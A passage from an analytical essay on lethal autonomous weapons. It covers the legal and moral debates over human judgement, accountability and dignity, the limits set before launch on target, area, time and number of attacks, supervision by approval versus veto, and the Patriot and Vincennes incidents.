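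A capable enough program might one day pass such tests, but Asaro also makes an argument that does not depend on the program's abilities. He argues that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake, which a machine would not fulfill even if it reached the right answer. He compares this to a court in which software replaced the judge and jury. Even if its verdicts were accurate, the accused would have lost the right to have people hear and weigh the case.

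Heyns cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which requires combatants "to be commanded by a person". This is weak support because the phrase comes from the conditions that militias must meet to count as lawful belligerents, and an autonomous weapon sent out by an army still has a commander. Asaro's point about the duty to deliberate is stronger, but it doesn't settle the main question. Although nearly everyone accepts that some person must deliberate, they disagree about whether a commander can do so once for a whole class of possible strikes. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which suggests that at least part of the deliberation may happen during planning.

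In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin sees no need to read further requirements into the law. Existing rules already forbid using a weapon that cannot distinguish adequately or attack proportionately, and Arkin would extend them only once someone shows they are inadequate.

In September 2026 states moved some way towards Asaro's position. According to Human Rights Watch, the expert group's final report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting that followed shows that states can interpret this requirement broadly. Italy's delegate said that people exercise human judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A person who sets a weapon's target profile and search area exercises judgement indirectly, so a state that never reviews individual strikes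 could still claim to comply. Russia's delegate called human control important for compliance but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods. Panama's delegate regretted that the report lacked guidance on applying judgement and control in practice.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks the reader to imagine an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction and no confusion about orders. The machine has reasons, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, but Sparrow finds nobody to try in the pilot's place:

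- Waging war justly requires that someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
- The programmers cannot fairly bear it for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
- The commander cannot fairly bear it either, if orders influenced the machine's choice but did not determine it.
- The machine cannot bear it, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
- Therefore it is wrong to use such machines in war.

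Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy, arguing that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. On the second premise, Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are not blamed for what their children do after leaving home. Programmers would still be to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong target. As for the commander, Sparrow expects autonomous machines to resemble child soldiers. Children act independently enough that the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, yet they are too young to be blamed themselves.

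The argument applies to fewer weapons than its title suggests. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in that it sometimes acts unpredictably, using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the officer who accepted the risk is responsible. This exception covers the Harpy. It probably also covers drones that use image classifiers, because a classifier can surprise its makers without having aims of its own.

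Other philosophers doubt that responsibility ever disappears. Michael Robillard, writing in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by arguing that the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility. This works well for the weapons armies have now. If a machine did form and revise its own goals, a court could still use the chain of command to decide whom to charge, but Sparrow could still object that the charge was unfair.

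Criminal law has an accountability gap even for much simpler machines, because war crimes generally require a guilty mind. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court punishes "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians, and it generally requires both intent and knowledge. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a lower standard in the case of Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, holding that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones but not merely negligent ones. Under that standard, an officer who sends a munition over a market knowing that it confuses stalls with lorries could be convicted, but not one who relied on plausible test results.

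Command responsibility does not close this gap. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine presupposes that the subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Heyns also wondered whether commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to justify convicting them. Treating the commander as the attacker and the machine as the weapon makes more sense, but then the prosecution must again prove the commander's own intent or recklessness.

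Human soldiers already make honest mistakes for which nobody goes to prison. With autonomous weapons, events that would normally prove murder, such as the destruction of a surrendering column, could also happen without anyone being guilty.

State responsibility covers more of these cases. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Victims do not have to prove that an individual committed a crime, but they must show that the state broke a rule, which is difficult if its forces took every feasible precaution and the weapon still failed. Enforcement is also weak because one country's courts generally cannot hear claims about what another country's forces did in war. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing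 290 people. The United States did not agree to pay the victims' families until 1996, when it settled for $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

Compensation also falls short of what many critics want. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch treats the prosecution of serious violations as part of victims' right to a remedy, and warns that operators may escape liability because they cannot understand how the software reached its result. Heyns listed possible solutions, including naming the responsible person before the weapon is used, dividing responsibility among several people, and recording every lethal use for later review. Robots could improve accountability by leaving a digital trail, although the Ukrainian drones reportedly used in 2024 sent back no video.

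Naming a responsible person in advance seems the most promising of these solutions, provided that the person has seen honest test results and is free to refuse the launch. An officer in that position has little reason to call the responsibility unfair. States have not agreed on such details. The 2026 elements include accountability measures, but France's delegate listed their practical implementation among the subjects that still need work.

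### Dignity and the public conscience

Heyns thought it might be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if it obeyed the law and saved lives on average. According to the dignity argument, anyone who takes a life must be able to grasp its value, and a machine cannot do so because it is not alive. It merely matches a person to a set of data. Killing by machine therefore violates the victim's dignity, whether civilian or enemy soldier. In a later talk, which Human Rights Watch quoted in its 2018 report on the Martens clause, Heyns said that people become "zeros and ones" in a weapon's sights. He believed that no level of technical performance could outweigh this objection.

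One objection to the dignity argument is that a soldier gains nothing from being killed by a human rather than a machine. Gunners and bomber crews already kill people they have never seen, let alone considered as individuals. Amanda Sharkey (2018) acknowledges that other weapons also compromise dignity and that the concept is ambiguous, and she advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

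Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that it concerns how people ought to treat one another, not what the victim gains. Most people would object to a program sentencing a prisoner, even if a judge would have imposed the same sentence. The comparison is limited, because a soldier under shellfire has no chance to speak, as the accused does at trial, and war already lacks most of the other procedures that protect dignity in a courtroom. On Heyns's account, what remains is that a human being decides to kill and has to live with the consequences.

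Holding to this principle could do serious harm. If machines killed five civilians in operations where soldiers would have killed ten, an absolute ban would result in five more civilian deaths. Sparrow's later paper *Robots and respect* (2016) concedes that the case for autonomous targeting in certain restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged. Sparrow still objects to it there, arguing that the principle of distinction rests on more than its good consequences. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, whom Asaro quotes, find such objections hard to debate because the reasoning "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not". That seems a fair description of the deadlock. The moral principle also applies most directly to weapons whose target profile is a person, and hardly at all to a gun that shoots down missiles.

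Campaigners use the Martens clause to give these moral objections legal weight. Human Rights Watch argues that the clause, which fills gaps in treaty law, applies to autonomous weapons because existing treaties govern them only in general terms. It adds that machines without compassion cannot satisfy "the principles of humanity" and that public opposition shows what the "dictates of public conscience" are. It concludes that states should ban the weapons.

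Human Rights Watch objects that reading the Martens Clause as only a reminder that customary law still applies makes its words about humanity and conscience redundant. Some lawyers treat humanity and conscience as independent legal standards, so that a weapon that offends either is unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a position in between and used them to settle doubts about what other rules mean. It is doubtful whether a judgement made at launch satisfies Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, so on Cassese's reading the clause could favour requiring a human judgement closer to the strike.

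The evidence about public conscience is less convincing. In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, 55% of Americans opposed the trend towards fully autonomous weapons. Among active-duty military personnel the figure was 73%, even though they stood to gain most from sending machines in their place. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the wording of questions influences polls, and also cites the views of experts and governments. But a 55% majority is a weak basis for a rule that would bind every army, and Arkin thinks the Martens Clause will be hard to rely on until lawyers agree on what it means.

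Human Rights Watch's best precedent is the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted under the CCW in 1995 after critics had called the weapons abhorrent to the conscience of humanity. The ban shows that moral revulsion can lead states to prohibit a weapon in advance. It also suggests that revulsion alone is not enough, since the lasers' opponents still thought they needed to negotiate a protocol.

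### Machines without fear or anger

Arkin thinks there might be a moral duty to use autonomous weapons if they broke the law less often than soldiers do, because using them would save civilian lives. Soldiers have always committed atrocities out of revenge, fear, frustration or contempt for the enemy, and sometimes because of poor training or unclear orders. Laws and training have not stopped them. A machine has none of these emotions and can hold fire even at the risk of its own destruction.

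With US Army funding, Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on an "ethical governor", software that checks a proposed attack against programmed rules of war and blocks it if it would break them. The team tested a prototype in simulation, and Arkin called the results "baby-steps". He also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already believe. This tendency contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Robots working beside soldiers could also report crimes they recorded.

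Arkin (2015) attached several conditions to this case:

- The machines should have only specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter like the one between the two Koreas.
- Armies should use them in high-intensity wars between states, where civilians are less likely to be present, and not against insurgents.
- They should work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them, and a person should be able to override them while they operate.
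- States should observe a moratorium until research has shown whether the humanitarian benefits are achievable, and then introduce the machines gradually.

Arkin also holds that a human must always bear responsibility for the use of autonomous weapons, and does not rule out a ban if they fail to reduce civilian casualties. This position gives little support to anyone who wants to deploy them quickly and without supervision. The choice of missions is also open to question, because a machine clearing rooms will encounter people who are surrendering or wounded, whose status is among the hardest things for it to recognise.

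In September 2026, Russia went further than Arkin, who had described a possible result of long research. The Russian delegate told the preparatory meeting that "already at this stage" autonomous weapons offer big advantages that can significantly reduce harm, and used this to oppose new restrictions. The statement gave no figures or examples. The claim may hold for particular uses, such as a defensive gun that stops a missile before it reaches a crowded port, but no published false alarm rates support it for weapons that search for targets near civilians.

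Asaro disputes Arkin's comparison of the machine with a frightened soldier. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger while leaving decisions to humans, and if software can identify civilians better than people can, it could also advise the operator. The fair comparison is therefore between an autonomous weapon and a calm operator using equally good software. Arkin's list of human failings counts much less against such an operator, although remote crews still make mistakes, as in the drone strikes Arkin cites.

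A machine that feels no fear or anger also feels no mercy. Heyns accepted that robots would not torture or rape unless someone programmed them to, but pointed out that soldiers sometimes show more restraint than the law requires. A machine built to meet the legal minimum would never do so. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of dispassion*, argue that autonomous killing dehumanises those who carry it out as well as those who die, and that it wears down moral restraint by making killing more routine and easier to authorise. A machine also has no conscience that might make it refuse an order, which would be dangerous in an army whose leaders wanted a massacre.

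Heyns also raised the possibility that autonomous weapons could reduce casualties in each war but increase the total by making it easier for governments to start wars. If civilian deaths per war fell by half but states fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Nobody has evidence for these numbers, but a weapon's record in individual attacks could not rule them out.

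### What better machines would settle

If trials in realistic conditions showed that a weapon misidentified civilians a tenth as often as the best human crew with the same sensors, objections based on recognition errors would be much weaker in those conditions. The case for autonomy would also become a humanitarian one, as Arkin hopes.

Proportionality would be harder to settle, because a trial needs correct answers to score against. Testers can check whether an object was a lorry, but they can't check in the same way whether six civilian deaths would have been excessive in an attack on it, since reasonable commanders disagree. Better software could estimate the number of deaths more accurately, but somebody would still have to decide how much destroying the lorry was worth.

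More accurate autonomous weapons would leave fewer victims of mistaken attacks, but a larger share of those victims would have nobody to blame. An officer who uses a weapon that attacks the wrong object one time in five is plainly reckless. If the rate is one in 10,000, using the weapon may be entirely reasonable, and nobody may be at fault when the rare error occurs. Compensation without proof of fault could help these victims' families, and states could agree to pay it without waiting for technical advances.

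*A Hazard to Human Rights* states that autonomous weapons would still violate human dignity even if technology overcame the difficulties in assessing a target. Anyone who accepts this dignity argument has no reason to wait for test results before opposing the weapons. Without it, opponents need another reason to oppose a weapon that does spare civilians.

Better machines would also make Asaro's alternative, in which software advises and a person decides, more attractive on humanitarian grounds but harder to maintain in combat. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that the speed of fighting and enemy attacks on communications would push armies to remove the human from the decision, and that once one state did so, its rivals would have a strong incentive to follow. The strength of that pressure depends on the task. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, whereas a unit that spends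 an afternoon searching for lorries usually has time to ask a person, unless jamming has cut the link.

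## Limits set before launch: targets, area, time and number of attacks

A commander who may lose contact with a weapon has to decide before launch what it can attack. The usual way to do this without choosing each target is to limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A further limit prevents the weapon from changing any of these by itself. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's expert group asked in 2023 for limits on target types, duration and scope. The group's December 2025 draft also covers the number of attacks and changes to the mission.

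The ICRC derives the need for such limits from existing law. Commanders who do not know which target the weapon will strike must make sure that every strike it could make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. They must also allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. Nobody can do this for an unlimited range of possible strikes. Together, the limits reduce the possible strikes to a number that a person can assess.

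Armies already set limits on autonomous weapons before launch, partly because soldiers need to predict what a weapon will do so they can keep out of its way. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) found that, with all existing autonomous weapons, a person can determine where, when and for how long the weapon operates, and what it may attack.

### What each limit does and how it can fail

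Restricting target types helps a commander meet the duties of distinction and target verification. If a munition responds only to the signals of one type of military radar, nearly everything that matches its target profile will be a military objective. The limit achieves little if the permitted type is broad. Under the December 2025 draft, states should restrict these weapons to "military objects", which could include a van that soldiers have borrowed. The ICRC proposes a stricter limit, military objectives by nature, which would exclude the van. Even a narrow target type doesn't account for an object's surroundings, since a radar beside a clinic sends out the same signal as one in an empty field.

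Limits on area mainly concern proportionality and precautions, because they determine which civilians could be near a strike. A commander can study a small district, draw the boundary to exclude a village, and sometimes keep civilians away. SIPRI gives the example of air-defence units that warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay out while a weapon is active. Armies have also fenced off minefields and put up signs, but these did not protect civilians well enough.

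Setting a boundary for an attack does not make everything inside it a lawful target. Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I forbids bombardment that treats several separate military objectives in a town as a single one. The boundary may also fail for technical reasons. If an enemy interferes with satellite navigation, a munition may search the wrong valley while its software records that it is in the right one. An automatic shutdown triggered by leaving the area would not help, because it would depend on the same faulty position data.

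A time limit keeps a commander's assessment from going out of date. It also supports the duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, but how much the limit matters for that duty depends on when the attack begins. SIPRI holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, because from then on anyone in the area who fits the target profile is in direct danger. On another view, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If SIPRI is right, the duty to cancel applies throughout a six-hour patrol, and a commander who cannot intervene has a strong reason to keep the patrol short.

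Circumstances can still change before the time limit expires, for instance if soldiers leave a house ten minutes after launch. Timing can also matter more than duration. For example, a two-hour attack at night may endanger fewer people on a market road than a 20-minute attack at noon. In the September 2026 debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the American delegate said that the right measure is sometimes to change the time or place of an attack instead of limiting its duration or area.

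A cap on the number of attacks limits the total harm if the commander's assumptions were wrong. It also serves proportionality, because each further strike can bring less military advantage. Destroying the first of four radars may open a route for aircraft. Once the aircraft have returned, destroying the fourth may achieve very little but endanger people living nearby just as much. The chair's revised text in September 2026 dropped the reference to the number of attacks. Norway's delegate wanted it back, calling a cap that requires fresh authorisation "a very practical way" to keep results in line with the commander's intent. Nigeria and the ICRC also asked for it, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement made during the same session, listed the cap among the restrictions worth keeping.

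A cap on the number of attacks does not make any single attack more accurate, and it is redundant for a loitering munition that destroys itself in its first strike. For such munitions, the relevant limit is the number the commander launches, since 50 munitions capped at one attack each can still carry out 50 attacks.

The other limits are reliable only if the weapon cannot change them. Under the December 2025 draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This measure supports the ban on indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC warns that if a weapon's functioning changes after activation, its users may be unable to predict or limit its effects, which could make it indiscriminate by nature.

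The word "significantly" is hard to apply to some changes. Flying around a storm is a minor change and adding lorries to a list of radars is a major one, but a classifier that keeps learning during the patrol is harder to judge. It may begin to accept shapes as rocket launchers that it would have rejected at launch. The target listed in the mission order would still be "rocket launchers", but the weapon would now attack other things as well.

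States also disagree about which changes need a person's approval. Israel's delegate argued that a system may lawfully update itself within constraints people set beforehand, and wanted to bar only changes that would violate IHL. Belgium's delegate worried that a manufacturer's employee might approve a change, and wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system. Türkiye accepted the clause on the understanding that it allows autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation", according to the United Nations transcript. Navigation is unlikely to cause much trouble, but if self-protection includes returning fire, the authorisation covers targets that nobody could list before launch.

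### When limits can replace accuracy

The detector in the earlier vehicle example finds 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In an area with 10 vehicles of each kind, 98% of the vehicles it flags are military. Suppose a commander approves a six-hour patrol on that basis, but civilian vehicles then arrive at 15 an hour as people leave a nearby town, while the military vehicles stay where they are. The table shows the average result if the weapon scanned the whole area at different times and had not yet attacked anything.

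| Time since launch | Civilian vehicles in the area | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 10 | 9.5 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 1 hour | 25 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 3 hours | 55 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 90% |
| 6 hours | 100 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 83% |

By the end of the six-hour patrol, 90 more civilian vehicles have arrived and the share of correct flags has fallen to 9.5 / 11.5, or 83%, although the software is the same. A commander who wants at least 95% of the flags to be right has to either end the patrol after one hour or, to patrol for all six, use a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the original rate.

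This works only while the commander's information about the area remains accurate. The one-hour limit is based on 15 vehicles arriving each hour. If the army closes another road and all 90 arrive in the first ten minutes, the weapon will spend the remaining 50 minutes at 83% without breaking any of its limits.

The figure also falls if military vehicles leave. With one military vehicle and 10 civilian ones, the share is 0.95 / 1.15, again 83%, even though no civilians have arrived. Each military vehicle destroyed also lowers the figure, because civilian vehicles then make up more of those that remain. This is another reason to cap the number of attacks. If 83% of flags are right, then on average three attacks will hit half a civilian vehicle, whereas attacking everything flagged in the last row of the table would hit two.

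The ICRC wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. With that limit, even a weapon with a poor detector would be safe for civilians, but only if the commander correctly judges that none are present and none arrive before the weapon's patrol ends.

### Three phrases for human control

Much of the diplomatic argument has been about what to call the control these limits are supposed to provide. The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The word "meaningful" rules out control by a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation. In later papers, the group asked for predictable technology, accurate information about where the weapon will be used, timely human judgement with a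 chance to intervene, and accountability. It also argued that a person should make a new legal judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, credit the phrase with a "constructive ambiguity" that let states discuss human control without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins, but many substantive questions about its content remained open. The phrase still appears in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement published on 18 November.

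Since 2012, US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has required designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...". American officials say that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that it requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. The directive sets no maximum time or area for attacks, but a weapon must complete them within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise stop or obtain further input from an operator.

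The December 2025 draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which draws on both traditions. It keeps the word "control" but lets the amount and form vary. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether the phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

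According to the United Nations transcript, the chair told the preparatory meeting that the report states adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment" rather than "human judgment and control". The change of order mattered to several delegations. Israel's delegate thought that the older wording, presented as a single concept, suggested ongoing control over the weapon's operation. Pakistan's delegate replied that "control" without "human" before it could suggest that a machine might control itself. Belgium's delegate recalled that even the older wording was a compromise for states that had wanted meaningful human control.

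### A six-hour patrol against radars

Suppose an officer wants to send an uncrewed aircraft with four missiles over a district 30 kilometres across. For six hours, it will attack the source of any signal that matches one type of military air-defence radar. The radars are mounted on lorries, so they can move. The officer expects jamming to prevent any contact with the aircraft until it returns.

Article 36's version of meaningful human control would rule out this patrol. The aircraft could carry out four attacks based on a single decision, and the officer would receive no new information and have no chance to intervene. The group's conditions would be easier to meet if the aircraft sent each match to an officer for a decision. A short search for a single radar in a small, well-observed area might also meet them if someone could still call the aircraft back.

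Under the American requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgement, the patrol could go ahead, because the officer exercised judgement over how, when and where to use force by choosing the radar type, the district and the six hours. The directive does not rule out the patrol merely because the link is lost. The officer must still obey the law of war, and the launch could be unlawful if the officer knows that one of the radars is often parked beside a clinic. The phrase "appropriate levels" adds no fixed limit to those the law already sets.

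Under the December 2025 draft, the answer depends on the district. The draft requires that those responsible be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects, and that a person assess the legal obligations. An officer could probably do this for an empty desert, where a radar would have nothing near it. On the edge of a city, a lorry could drive within six hours to any of hundreds of places that nobody has checked. The lack of a communications link would not by itself breach the draft, which accepts a self-destruction or self-deactivation mechanism in place of timely deactivation by a person.

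The draft would leave the judgement about the district to the state using the weapon. The ICRC's delegate pointed out in September that the proposed measures were already general and contained no maximum area or duration. The delegate was arguing against weakening them further, but without a maximum they would rule out little. A state could set a limit of 60 hours and still comply with the measure on duration. For this patrol, an agreed maximum or a duty to confirm that the district is empty of civilians would make more difference than the choice between "meaningful" and "context-appropriate".

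### When jamming cuts the link

The main military objection to tight limits is that they reduce the benefit of autonomy when it is most needed. Once jamming cuts its link, a remotely piloted aircraft is of little use, but an autonomous one can keep searching. Suppose a radar crew transmits only once, for a few minutes, at a random time within six hours and from a random place in the district. An aircraft that can cover the whole district for six hours will detect the signal. Limiting it to one hour reduces the chance of detection to one in six, and also limiting it to a quarter of the district reduces the chance to one in 24. The army then has to send many more aircraft or put a pilot within range of the enemy's missiles.

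Limits set before launch do not need a communications link, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. A clock and a stored map still work under jamming, though the weapon also needs a way to find its position without satellites. Jamming is a much bigger problem for rules that depend on the link, such as one requiring fresh authorisation after every second attack. The American delegate noted that intervening in a weapon's operation is sometimes not feasible, and wanted the text to require intervention only where it is feasible.

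Commanders can also loosen one limit if they tighten another. A weapon that attacks only one type of military radar may be acceptable on a long patrol over empty land, while one that attacks lorries might have to stop after a few minutes. China's delegate argued against listing duration and area because battlefields vary, and proposed keeping only target types. That would remove the limits that matter most in the vehicle example, where the traffic changed but the type of target stayed the same.

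Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Many states that want strong rules agree. The ICRC's delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. Sri Lanka's delegate took a stricter view, calling the word "indirect" a legal loophole that would reduce control to programming before the mission.

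States also disagree about whether a decision made before launch is enough. Israel's delegate argued that IHL does not require a human determination for each use, and that people can exercise judgement through measures taken beforehand. Norway's delegate accepted that a determination before activation may sometimes be enough, but said that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires a reassessment when circumstances change. Norway therefore wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates.

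Singapore's delegate objected that nobody could intervene meaningfully in an air-defence system when threats arrive within seconds. Norway answered that a person needs to be able to intervene only when the law requires a judgement. Norway's test seems workable. A gun that fires for a few seconds at an incoming missile leaves no time for a new judgement, so nobody needs to be able to intervene. But if a weapon operates in a district for six hours, civilians may well move in, and an officer without a communications link to the weapon could do nothing about it.

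Pakistan's delegate drew a related distinction between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, the ability to act. An officer may study the district conscientiously, launch in good faith and still be unable to stop the third missile. If jamming is likely, care before launch has to make up for the missing capacity, so the officer should base the limits on the busiest traffic the district could plausibly see during the patrol.

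## Human supervision while the weapon is operating

As long as the communications link works, a person can influence an attack after launch either by approving each target before the weapon strikes or by monitoring the weapon and vetoing an attack that would otherwise go ahead. Engineers often describe the person as "in the loop" in the first case and "on the loop" in the second.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, describes two modes of the American air-defence missile system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

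Approval and veto differ most when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor is too overloaded, distracted or unsure to respond, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while one subject only to a veto does. Firing is usually the safer default for a gun defending a ship against a missile seconds away, but usually not for a munition looking for lorries near a town.

### What a supervisor needs

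For a veto to count, the supervisor must have:

- information about the target and its surroundings, preferably from a source other than the sensor that selected it
- time to examine that information before the weapon strikes
- an understanding of how the weapon classifies objects and when it tends to be wrong
- authority to stop the attack without asking permission or fearing punishment for excessive caution
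- a working link that delivers the stop command in time (fail-safe mechanisms have to cover the case where it breaks).

The more weapons one person supervises, the less time they have to check each target. If a supervisor oversees 12 weapons that each present a target every two minutes, they have 120 / 12 = 10 seconds per decision. If a proper check takes 40 seconds, they can check only a quarter of the targets.

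Suppose also that 5% of the targets presented are civilian, and that the supervisor chooses which targets to check at random and always judges them correctly. In one hour the weapons present 360 targets, 18 of them civilian, and the supervisor checks 90. If the weapons have enough ammunition, the average results are as follows.

| Rule | Targets checked | Military targets attacked | Civilian targets attacked |
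|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | 90 | 85.5 | 0 |
| Veto | 90 | 342 | 13.5 |

If the supervisor must approve each attack, all the civilians are spared, but three quarters of the military targets are lost. No military targets are lost if the supervisor has a veto instead, but the supervisor then stops only 4.5 of the 18 attacks on civilians. The army would need four supervisors to check every target, or weapons that each present a target only every eight minutes. Even then, some targets would go unchecked, because they do not arrive evenly and several weapons may report at once.

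The approval row also assumes that the supervisor doesn't approve strikes on unchecked targets. A supervisor under pressure to produce strikes may instead spend ten seconds on each target and approve nearly all of them, and the results would then be much closer to those in the veto row.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down by Patriot in 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen in the Tornado.

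According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had followed their rules of engagement. The inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about, which the inquiry thought was most likely a loss of power. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used, though equipment without power would probably not have answered in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

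Patriot crews also learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training focused on recognising generic threats and neglected false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew had the authority to hold fire but almost no basis for doubting the computer's answer. Their only check on it was the identification query, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the answer. It is unclear whether they approved the shot or failed to veto it. According to the British summary, they launched the missile, but Hawley's account implies that the system was in automatic mode.

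Commanders then wanted another check before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. About ten days later, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to make their launchers ready. Hawley writes that this officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White, who was returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004).

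The standby order had created an improvised form of approval, but the person giving approval did not realise it. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended reprimanding the officer for not doing so. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

Hawley concludes that the Army trusted the system naively, prepared its crews badly, and failed to recognise that supervising an automated weapon is a different job from operating one. The general in charge of air-defence training described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People struggle to stay alert for that long, and when something goes wrong they need time to work out what is happening. Hawley calls an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew "a de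 facto fully automated system". The Pentagon's requirement of "positive human control" did not help much, because officials thought having somebody at the console satisfied it.

Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so his account partly vindicates his own work, but the British inquiry's findings on training support it. He accepts automatic operation when necessary, such as against a mass ballistic missile attack that would overwhelm human operators. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this restriction effectively removed Patriot from the fight.

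### The Vincennes and the opposite mistake

People aboard the USS Vincennes made the decision to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. The Navy's investigation supports a more limited claim. The ship's systems had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and people rather than the system had labelled it a hostile fighter.

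On either account, the Vincennes crew disbelieved correct data in their ship's computers. The Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. Teaching supervisors to distrust machines would help prevent the second kind of error but make the first more likely. Supervisors need to know when to trust a machine, which is much harder to teach.

In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) uses both cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. This is a useful corrective to blaming the operator, who can use only the information the designers chose to display. Designers who never talk to operators may not know what they will need in a crisis.

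### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead someone to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

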